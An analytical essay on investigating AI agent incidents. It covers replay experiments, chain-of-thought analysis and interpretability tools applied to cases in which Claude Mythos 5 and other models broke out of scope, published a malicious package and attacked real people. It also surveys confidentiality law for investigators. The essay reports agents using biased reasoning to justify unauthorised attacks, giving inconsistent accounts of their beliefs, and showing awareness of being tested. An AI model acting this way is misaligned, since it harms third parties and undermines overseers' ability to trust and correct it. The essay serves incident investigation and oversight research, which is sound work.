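Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than try to discover what it actually intended. Courts would also hold the people behind the program to standards such as reasonable care. If liability depended on an intention that the system lacks, companies could escape liability by using AI. The law often asks what people meant to protect their freedom, for example so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop them from speaking. Ayres and Balkin see no such freedom to protect in today's AI.

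Some researchers have scientific doubts too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that studies of AI "scheming" often describe models as willing or pretending when the results show only what the models did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is difficult to infer a model's beliefs and goals from its behaviour. We can work out what a dog believes about unattended food from how it behaves because we know that it wants the food. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two would explain the same action. The most convincing evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what the model says it believes, but investigators won't always have such evidence.

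Those are good reasons to describe behaviour first, but the developer also needs to know why the agent acted as it did to choose a remedy. If an agent published malware because it mistook the internet for a simulation, the developer should give it better information and train it to weigh evidence properly. If it was indifferent to the harm, better information won't help, and the developer has to change its training or block such actions. If it was pursuing the harm, the developer should stop using the model, because it may try again by other means and hide what it is doing.

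Investigators can answer much of the scientific objection by defining their claims in terms of behaviour. For example, "The agent was indifferent to the harm" could mean that it published the package about as often with clear evidence that the victims were real as without it. Other investigators could then repeat the test and dispute the result.

Ayres and Balkin have the better argument on compensation, because a victim whose database an agent has broken into shouldn't have to prove what the agent was thinking. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) nevertheless suggests holding developers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm is negligent or accidental. This may be fair, but it would give developers another reason to withhold the evidence investigators need to establish intent.

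## How investigators test what a model believed and why it acted

Investigators of an AI incident can change part of a transcript and run the same model again from that point to see whether it acts differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) combined such replays with three other methods to find out why Claude had broken into real companies' systems. In October, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the attack that Claude Mythos 5 attempted during AISI's test.

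### The four methods

The methods need different kinds of access, and two of them depend on what the model writes about itself.

| Method | Needs the transcript | Needs to run the model | Needs the model's internals | Relies on the model's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Questioning the model at a paused point | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Replay with edited evidence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
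| Reading internal activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Investigators read the chain of thought step by step and compare what the model wrote about each new piece of evidence with what it did next. A long run has thousands of steps, so they usually have another AI model sort the reasoning into categories, then check some of the results by hand. They need the full reasoning text because the summaries that developers often supply can be misleading. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full report, found refusals to continue in 15% to 45% of transcripts with summarised reasoning, depending on the model. They think the refusals came from a separate model that wrote the summaries. An investigator with only the summaries might have mistaken these refusals for the agent's own. Even the full text is incomplete evidence, since a model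 doesn't write down everything that affects its actions.

Investigators question the model by cutting off the transcript at a chosen step, adding a message from a person and collecting the model's answers. They ask many times because the answers vary, and they ask at many steps to see how the answers change over the run. Wording also affects the answers. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often produced a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" A model may also judge its situation more carefully when answering a direct question than in the middle of a task.

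In a replay, investigators edit the evidence in the transcript before a chosen step and let the model continue from there for one or more steps. In longer replays, another AI model makes up the tools' outputs, so the agent's actions don't affect the outside world. Investigators count how often the model takes the harmful action and compare this with replays of the unedited transcript. They don't have to trust anything the model says about itself. But the added evidence may look artificial, and the made-up outputs may contain mistakes. The transcript also still includes the model's earlier misconduct, which may lead it to do more of the same.

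Anthropic used two tools to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns the activations at one point into a description roughly a paragraph long. The template lens measures how closely the activations resemble the average pattern that comes before a particular word, such as "probably". The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes include invented details, and the lens scores only single words, so Anthropic gives more weight to cases where the two agree.

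Anthropic says it trusts a model's chain of thought and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is reasonable given how new the other methods are, although the company's mistake in July came from trusting the chain of thought.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic blamed the attacks on the models' false belief that their targets were simulated, which they had reached "arguably reasonably". It changed its view in September, based mostly on evidence about Mythos 5 and the package the model had published on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

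Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident in isolation to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it did not address whether the output was real.

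The comparison probably overstates the bias. The separate instances had to answer the question, while the agent could ignore it and had also read Anthropic's false statement about the internet. A person given the same assurance by the organisers would also have been slow to believe the evidence. But that doesn't explain why the agent's doubts vanished so quickly. It once wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet", but by its next action it was again fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

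Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400, even though the evidence that it was on the real internet had grown stronger. The figure also fell to almost nothing after the first compaction, in which the software replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary, but jumped to about 40% after the second. The answers therefore seem to have depended partly on how each summary described the situation.

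In another test, Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read. The model then acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm right after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%). Anthropic describes both effects as small. The private-note result looks worse for the model, because an honest answer shouldn't depend on who will read it. But it could also be another effect of wording, since a private note may invite more speculation than a formal answer.

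When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when challenged, without any new evidence. At least one of these answers can't have been an honest report of what it believed, but the test doesn't show which.

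The most informative replays began at action 67, just before the model committed to publishing the package. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as details of genuine security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful action stayed at about 45%. At action 58, before it had done any harm, it went outside its sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, regardless of the evidence.

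The 88% is the share of replays in which the model raised the possibility that the target was real, not the probability it gave to that possibility. An agent that saw a one-in-ten chance of harming real people would count towards the 88%, and might still think the risk worth taking. So these replays don't prove that Mythos 5 was indifferent to harm. They do count against the July explanation, because if a false belief was the main reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have made an attack less likely.

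Anthropic then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 no longer published the package by its original route in any replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. Mythos 5 seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue, since an agent that didn't care whether its victims were real would have ignored the line.

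A reminder of the rules had a similar but weaker effect. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before the harmful step, 55% when there was one turn in between, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions give it a kind of momentum. Investigators would have missed this decline if they had tested only the immediate reminder.

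The activations add little evidence. When Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the template lens found patterns linked to words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning called it simulated. The autoencoder also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model denied any harm. But in those answers the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description like "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own.

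### Replays that tell one mistake from another

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth responded to different edits, which suggests that they attacked for different reasons.

| Model | Unedited replays | Edited replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Harmful action in about 45% | Signs that the internet was real: about 45%. Outright statement that it was real: 0% by the original route |
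| Opus 4.7 | Action against the real company in about 69% | Record of an established business: about 67%. Notice that access was not permitted: about 23%. Ban from the operator: 0% |
| Internal research model | Stopped within 10 turns in 5.5% | Invented company name: stopped in 0%. Reasoning that began by stating that the situation was real: stopped in 100% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, but permission did matter. In 89% of its answers it said that it was working on a real company's system, and in 75% that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. Yet the question of authorisation had come up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. A developer could reasonably hope to correct this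 behaviour by setting clearer limits and training the model to ask who has authorised an attack.

The research model, which had stopped its attack on its own in the original incident, did so in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. Giving its reasoning a neutral opening raised the figure to 14% in Anthropic's tests. Investigators need a control like this because otherwise they may attribute an effect to the content of an edit when almost any interruption would have had the same effect.

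Anthropic also gave the research model a way to abandon the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model took this option in every replay, within four turns of finding that its intended target had gone offline. When it got the option later, while deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of replays. Ward and colleagues propose a similar test of intention, based on whether an agent would still act if it had no need to. The model evidently attacked strangers to finish the exercise, and had little reason to attack once it had an acceptable way to give up.

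### How many replays are enough?

A model varies from one replay to the next, so investigators need enough replays to tell the effect of an edit from chance. Suppose they want to know whether an edit reduces a harmful action from 45% of replays to 25%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard values for these choices are 1.96 and 0.84. The number of replays needed in each condition is then

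n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.45 − 0.25)² ≈ 86

Investigators would need about 172 replays, half with the edit and half without. With only 25 in each condition, they would detect the fall about a third of the time. Smaller effects need far more replays. Detecting a fall from 45% to 40% would take about 1,500 per condition, so there may still be a small effect when Anthropic reports that actions stayed near 45%. A jump from 11% to 88% is obvious after a handful of replays.

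The formula assumes that the replays are independent. This is roughly true if investigators only want to know what the model does after one exact piece of text, because each replay is a fresh attempt by the same model. But they usually want to know how the model behaves in general. Replays from one transcript share the same task, clues and earlier decisions, so they tend to turn out alike. Even a thousand replays can't show what the model would have done in a run that began differently. Anthropic noted the same limit in its follow-up questions, where more answers from the same actions would have been too highly correlated to add much precision.

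Investigators can account for correlation between replays from the same starting point by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replays per starting point and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten replays per starting point and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. Investigators would then need about 320 replays per condition, spread over 32 starting points, instead of the 86 they would need if replays were independent. Using the same starting points in both conditions would reduce the number needed, because some of the differences between starting points would cancel out.

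Replays are most useful when they start from points in separate runs, but an incident may have occurred in only one. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, while Mythos 5 published its package in only one. Investigators also choose to replay a run because it went wrong, so its early steps may be unusually likely to lead to harm.

### The same methods applied to the AISI attack

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presents findings on the most serious case, the attack on the software project. The case is a useful check on Anthropic's September results because AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, and its standing instructions to the model did not contradict this.

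Järviniemi and colleagues started their replays from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, using a compaction summary of the run instead of the full transcript. They removed words such as "personas", which wrongly implied that real people were simulated, and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the maintainer was outside the exercise's scope. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 replays per model of up to 50 turns each. In a separate test, they asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

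Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in three of 25. The samples are small, but they are large enough to show a difference of this size. The 95% confidence intervals are about 86% to 100% for 25 of 25 and about 3% to 31% for three of 25.

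The replays were a somewhat confusing test for the model. The edited summary banned the attack but still listed it among the next steps, and a real operator would normally put such a ban in the prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The contradiction doesn't explain why Mythos 5 chose to attack every time, though it could explain hesitation or mistakes.

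Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't attack. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

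The best evidence of bias comes from the arguments Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain such files too. Some arguments were circular, assuming that the exercise had a solution and concluding that, because attacking the maintainer was the only one left, the maintainer must be part of the exercise. A few answers cited the 2026 date as evidence, although that was the actual year.

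If the model had just been careless, some of its bad arguments should have pointed the other way. The researchers found none that did. Mythos 5 also made more bad arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability isn't a good explanation. The researchers knew the maintainer was real when they compiled the list, though, so they may have been slower to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion.

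As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had Opus 5 judge whether the tool outputs in the 25 replays justified this claim. Opus 5 found that the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, pointed neither way in six and supported a link in one. In the PyPI case, Anthropic also found that the model became surer of the simulation as it went on.

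Each body also built simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. AISI used 100 scenarios and ran each several times per model. Anthropic ran its models 150 times on exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
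| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 had by far the worst results in both. The large differences for the other models come partly from what each body counted. Anthropic treated faking an identity as severely harmful, and if AISI had done the same, its figure for Opus 4.8 would have been at least 27%. Anthropic also warns that the AI model running its exercises tried to provoke misconduct, so Anthropic's rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

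Practical obstacles, rather than restraint, sometimes kept a model from attacking. When Mythos 5 didn't attack, it mostly cited obstacles such as failing to open an account, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. With fewer obstacles, Mythos 5 might have attacked even more often.

### What the results support

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it often acted against people it could recognise as real when asked. Anthropic calls the first problem biased reasoning and AISI calls it motivated reasoning. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considered the model's conduct in AISI's test severe. The two teams shared and discussed their findings, and both used Claude models to classify results, so their agreement is weaker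 evidence than agreement between two independent inquiries would be. Still, they studied different incidents in September and October and got similar results.

Good evidence also supports Anthropic's charge of recklessness. Mythos 5 acknowledged the risk in most of its answers around the time it decided to publish, then published without systematically testing whether the internet was real. Neither Anthropic nor AISI found that the model wanted to hurt anyone. Anthropic saw no goal beyond the exercise in any of its incidents. AISI thinks the bias most likely came from a drive to finish the task, though it says this is hard to analyse.

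It's harder to say whether Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Its contradictory answers might mean that it concealed a belief, or that it had no settled belief and responded differently in different contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. In that case, there may be no single answer to what the model "really" believed, and investigators would do better to report what it did under each condition.

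The experiments also don't show where the bias came from. AISI suspects that training favoured models whose reasoning reached convenient conclusions, but it had no access to the training records. Anthropic did, and the records don't fit a simple version of that theory. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% towards the end. If training had directly rewarded the habit, it should have become more common, although the mild forms may have little to do with the severe one.

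### When the model recognises the test

Investigators learn less from replays and simulations if the model realises what they are. The results may be too alarming if the model behaves worse than it would in reality because it thinks its victims are simulated, or too reassuring if it behaves better because it suspects its conduct is being tested.

The first problem affects Anthropic's simulated exercises. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in its reasoning, and it was right. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such misconduct seriously, because models can make the same assumption about the real world. They cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Both Mythos 5 incidents began when a model wrongly made this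 assumption.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of AISI's simulated exercises, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked. Newer Claude models suspected a test much more often, and they also behaved better. Anthropic suggested in September that better training explained the improvement, while AISI won't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as the main disagreement between the two bodies.

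UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models and tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. However, in 89% of AISI's exercises it stated that its tool outputs were fabricated, so nobody can say how often it would have attacked people it thought were real. AISI left it out of the main replay results because of these statements.

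Awareness that a model doesn't write down is harder still to detect, and investigators can look for it only with access to the model's internals. Anthropic's readings suggest that it is increasing. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic didn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An investigator replaying an incident with such a model would need to know both.

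## What a developer may keep confidential, and from whom

Most of the experiments on Mythos 5 required running the model, and some required its training records. A developer can object to giving a foreign investigator such access on at least five grounds: trade secrets, security, personal data, legal privilege, and state secrets or export controls. These grounds can apply separately. A competitor can copy a training method without endangering anyone, while a leaked description of a safety filter may help criminals and be worthless to competitors. People often merge the grounds anyway. For example, *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, lists both trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse under security risks.

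Publication would normally defeat all five kinds of protection. Confidential disclosure to an investigator has more varied effects.

| Ground | What it protects | Against whom | Does confidential disclosure to an investigator defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, weights, unreleased products | Competitors | No, if the investigator must keep the secret |
| Security | Weights, unfixed flaws, details of filters | Thieves and attackers | No, but every extra copy is another target |
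| Personal data | Users' prompts, stolen records, names | Anyone without a lawful reason to see them | No, if the law permits the disclosure |
| Legal privilege | Lawyers' advice and preparation for lawsuits | Opponents in court, and investigators | Often yes |
| State secrets and export controls | Classified tests, controlled technology | Foreign governments | Often yes, if the investigator is foreign |

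### The five grounds

The common standard for trade secrets is Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. It covers information that is not generally known in its field, is valuable because it is secret, and is reasonably well protected. Holders must be able to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing such information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", for example by breaking a contract or a confidence. An investigator who uses legal powers to obtain a file and then keeps it confidential is not acting in that manner. Article 39 therefore helps a developer against an investigator who leaks the file, or a rival who knowingly buys a leaked copy, but doesn't give the developer a general right to refuse to hand it over.

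A private model's weights easily meet this standard, but many facts about an incident don't. The date OpenAI learned of the wiki takeover may be embarrassing, but it wouldn't help anyone build a model. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) also questions whether training data collected from public sources generally meets the standard.

Security is a better reason to worry about sharing details with investigators themselves, because even honest investigators can be hacked. A court can award damages for stolen weights but can't recover every copy. This is a stronger argument against making copies than against letting investigators examine the model. The need for secrecy can also end, since a description of a software flaw is much less dangerous once everyone has fixed the flaw.

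Personal data belongs to the people it describes, so a developer can't waive its users' privacy. It also shouldn't use that privacy as an excuse to withhold the rest of a file. Investigators can often work with a version that leaves out names and unrelated conversations. In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases, the agents were being tested, so much of the sensitive data in the transcripts probably came from the victims, who may want investigators to see it.

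Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. A developer has an unusually good reason to withhold privileged documents even from a trustworthy investigator, because most American federal appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily shows such a document to a government agency can no longer withhold it from people who sue the company. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. An engineer who told the company's lawyer that a test network was open still has to answer questions about the network.

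Companies can stretch legal privilege to cover a technical review by having their lawyers commission it. But after a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, an American court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. Investigators can avoid much of the dispute over privilege by asking for the original logs and interviewing staff directly.

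State secrecy rules and export controls protect a government's interests, so the developer may have no power to consent to disclosure. American officials refused Egypt some radar data on these grounds during the EgyptAir 990 inquiry. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but it abandoned the rule in May before companies had to comply. Under a similar rule, a foreign investigator might need American permission to receive a copy of the weights.

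### What aviation law keeps secret

ICAO's Annex 13 doesn't let a manufacturer withhold its designs from investigators. Countries must ensure that an investigation has "unrestricted access to all available evidential material without delay", and the annex makes no exception for trade secrets. It does restrict what the investigating country may later release for other purposes. The protected records are:

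- cockpit voice and image recordings, and transcripts of them;
- statements that people gave to the investigators;
- communications between people involved in operating the aircraft;
- medical or private information;
- air traffic control recordings;
- the investigators' analysis and opinions, and the draft report.

A manufacturer's drawings, test results and software are not on the list. ICAO recommends that countries consider whether other records need the same protection, so a country could add them. Even a listed record can become public if the competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to current and future investigations. The final report may include protected material only when it is relevant to the analysis.

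These rules mostly protect people's willingness to talk. Pilots might object to a cockpit microphone if broadcasters could play the recordings. Publishing a drawing of a valve, however, wouldn't make witnesses less honest. In an AI case, the closest equivalent to the cockpit recording is probably the engineers' statements. A model's chain of thought also resembles a cockpit recording, but the model doesn't have a pilot's privacy to protect. A developer might still keep less of the reasoning text if it expected every word to be published.

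ICAO's rules on handling records would suit AI investigations well. Under these rules, requests for a record should go to its original source where possible, so someone who wants a manufacturer's file for a lawsuit has to ask the manufacturer. ICAO also recommends that investigators keep only copies of records, and that countries agree on limits to disclosure before exchanging information.

National law fills in what Annex 13 leaves out. In the United States, the public can normally obtain any record that the NTSB receives, but section 1114(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for trade secrets. The NTSB may disclose them only to:

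- another US government body that asks for them for official use;
- a congressional committee responsible for the subject;
- a court, under an order that keeps them confidential;
- the public, to protect health and safety.

Before disclosing a company's confidential information to the public, the NTSB must let the company comment, unless the delay would be harmful. Any disclosure must be designed to preserve confidentiality. These rules are in the U.S. Code section *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, which a 2024 amendment extended from trade secrets to a wider class of confidential information.

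This list omits foreign investigators. That could create conflicting duties when the NTSB takes part in another country's inquiry, because Annex 13 obliges the NTSB's representative to share all relevant information. The manufacturer can avoid the problem by handing over its own documents, since section 1114(b) restricts the NTSB, not the company. An AI law modelled on that section should add foreign investigators who have accepted a duty of confidence to the list. The health and safety exception is worth copying unchanged, because several developers' models might share a weakness that one company would rather keep quiet.

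Courts can also give claimants evidence that the public doesn't see. Under another part of the U.S. Code, a judge may let a party have an unpublished cockpit recording if the party needs it for a fair trial, but must limit the recording's use to that case.

### Secrecy under the EU's AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the authorities, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. It doesn't entitle a developer to withhold those secrets from the authorities, whose powers to demand information come from other articles. But the authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. Investigators might need the deleted data if new evidence appeared years later, so the developer would have to keep the originals.

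Article 78 also allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. A foreign safety investigator with no regulatory powers might not qualify. The European authorities would be sharing material they had obtained as regulators, which makes it harder to keep a safety investigation separate from a case about penalties.

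Margoni and King argue that an authority, not the developer, should decide whether secrecy is justified. The developer would have to prove its claim, and the authority would record its reasons so that a court could review them. They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, an Austrian dispute over automated credit scoring. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company couldn't defeat a person's request for information merely by claiming a trade secret, and that an authority or court had to weigh the interests in each case. That judgment concerned people's right to information about their own data. Margoni and King extend its logic to the AI Act's transparency duties for general-purpose models, such as the duty to publish a summary of the training data. Applying it to incident investigations would be a further step, but a sensible one, because a company under investigation shouldn't decide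 which evidence is too sensitive to show.

### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit a government's power to demand source code, the instructions that programmers write. One is the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which Global Affairs Canada publishes as the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Under Article 19.16, no member may require access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. An investigator who asks for code after an incident isn't necessarily setting such a condition. The ban would matter more if a government threatened to take the model off the market unless the developer handed over the code.

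Even where the ban applies, a member's "regulatory body or judicial authority" may require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Under a footnote, making the code available in this way does not harm its status as a trade secret.

Weights are numbers produced by training, not written as source code, so they fit neither the ban nor the exception well. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", which doesn't describe a list of numbers, and the developer's source code doesn't contain the weights. On an ordinary reading, Canada could therefore demand an American model's weights without breaching Article 19.16, but the developer couldn't rely on the exception's safeguards. Developers would probably reply that weights do the job that code does in other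 software. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from the trade-compliance association ICPA, notes that the article doesn't expressly address weights or training data. In July the United States declined to renew the agreement in its current form, but its digital rules remain binding, and by October ICPA had found no formal proposal to settle the point. Transcripts and staff messages are ordinary records, so Article 19.16 shouldn't protect them.

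The exception clearly covers a foreign regulator from a member country. Canada could use it against OpenAI, for instance, over the agents' use of the University of Toronto's link shortener. It is less clear whether it covers a safety investigator. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air and marine accidents, is neither a regulator nor a court, so it may fall outside the exception, as might a similar body for AI. A regulator could make the demand on the investigators' behalf, but engineers might fear that whatever they handed over would lead to a fine. Austria isn't a member, so the agreement neither restricts nor helps it.

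Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that the exception applies only after harm has been documented, and that regulators may need to see the code before they can justify opening an investigation. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to inspect models before release, but weaker after an incident such as the wiki takeover, where the edit history alone gave investigators enough reason to start.

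The other agreement is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. According to the text in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, Article 14.17, like the USMCA, bans only demands for source code that are a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. It covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention algorithms or weights. Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for electronic commerce?* describes the protection more broadly, telling businesses that the agreement stops governments from demanding their source code.

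Unlike the USMCA, the CPTPP has no specific exception for investigations. A government would have to rely on the general exceptions that the CPTPP took over from an earlier agreement, the *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (World Trade Institute, 2016). These borrow from WTO rules on services and allow measures necessary to protect life or health, or to enforce certain laws, including safety laws. Proving that a demand was necessary would be harder than showing that it was part of a specific investigation. But the CPTPP's source code clause protects only software owned by someone from another member country, and the United States isn't a member. Britain could therefore demand source code from OpenAI or Anthropic without breaching the clause, whereas a Japanese developer could object.

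### The developer's case and the victims' case

A developer can argue that investigators trying to establish intent want to see its most valuable knowledge. Maienza observes in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* that an AI system's competitive edge often comes from how its developer trained it, not from its source code. If AI agents cause damage in a dozen countries, an agency in each might ask for the training records, and some of those countries may have AI companies that would like to read them. A leak could not be undone, and the developer might have no practical way to sue the government responsible. Stolen weights would also endanger the public, because thieves could remove the model's safeguards.

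Developers can also argue that confidentiality encourages them to look for problems. Anthropic, for example, discovered its incidents by searching its own transcripts. A company that had to send everything it found to foreign governments might search less carefully. American law accepts a version of this argument in aviation. The NTSB cannot disclose safety information that a company volunteered outside an accident investigation if doing so would discourage others from volunteering similar information.

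The victims can reply that they never agreed to take part in the test, and that the company that harmed them now decides what they may know about it. The company has an obvious reason to call embarrassing facts trade secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can impede the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that even a system's basic functions are proprietary. Secrecy also makes it harder for victims to prove negligence. To do so, they need to know what staff had seen in earlier tests and who approved the next one, information that would not help a competitor train a model.

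Their best evidence is that Anthropic withdrew much of its July explanation in September, after experiments that no outsider could have run. The company seems to have made an honest mistake, but a victim who had accepted the first explanation could not have discovered it.

The developer has a better case than the victims for keeping weights and unfixed weaknesses confidential, because a leak could do more damage than the incident, but not for keeping back what happened and what the company knew. The argument about voluntary searches supports some protection for companies that report their own incidents, but it doesn't justify withholding the results from an investigator who is bound to secrecy.

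### Sorting the evidence on the Mythos 5 package

The case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package shows how an investigator might apply these distinctions. The table assumes that the investigator has a legal duty of confidence.

| Evidence | Who should see it | Main reason for any limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, sequence of actions, number of systems affected | Public | None |
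| Wording of the prompt about internet access and scope | Public | None, once the exercise's answers are removed |
| Replay results and the share of actions that monitors flagged | Public | None |
| Full transcript | Investigators; a redacted version for the public | Stolen credentials and attack instructions |
| Identity of the affected companies | Investigators, unless the companies agree to publication | The victims' own confidentiality |
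| Network settings, and messages between Anthropic and Irregular | Investigators; relevant findings for the public | Security, and other customers' information |
| Statements from staff | Investigators | Candour |
| How the filters and monitors work | Investigators, at the developer's site | Attackers could evade them |
| Training exercises and records | Investigators, at the developer's site | Trade secrets |
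| Weights, including the partly trained copy | Nobody outside needs a copy | Theft |
| Lawyers' advice | Nobody outside | Legal privilege |

Anthropic has already published much of what belongs in the first three rows, so it would struggle to argue that such facts are too valuable to reveal. It has even disclosed that it trained the released version of Mythos 5 without the exercises on impossible tasks. Competitors could learn from that disclosure, as could any other developer that might make the same mistake.

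Investigators need to see more of the transcript than the public does. They need the credentials to trace how Mythos 5 got into the security company's database, but the public only needs to know that the company's scanner had exposed them. Removing the model's reasoning because it looks bad would be harder to defend. If Anthropic removed the passage in which Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet, readers would lose the best evidence against the July explanation. An investigator should therefore compare the redacted version with the original and publish the reason for each kind of cut.

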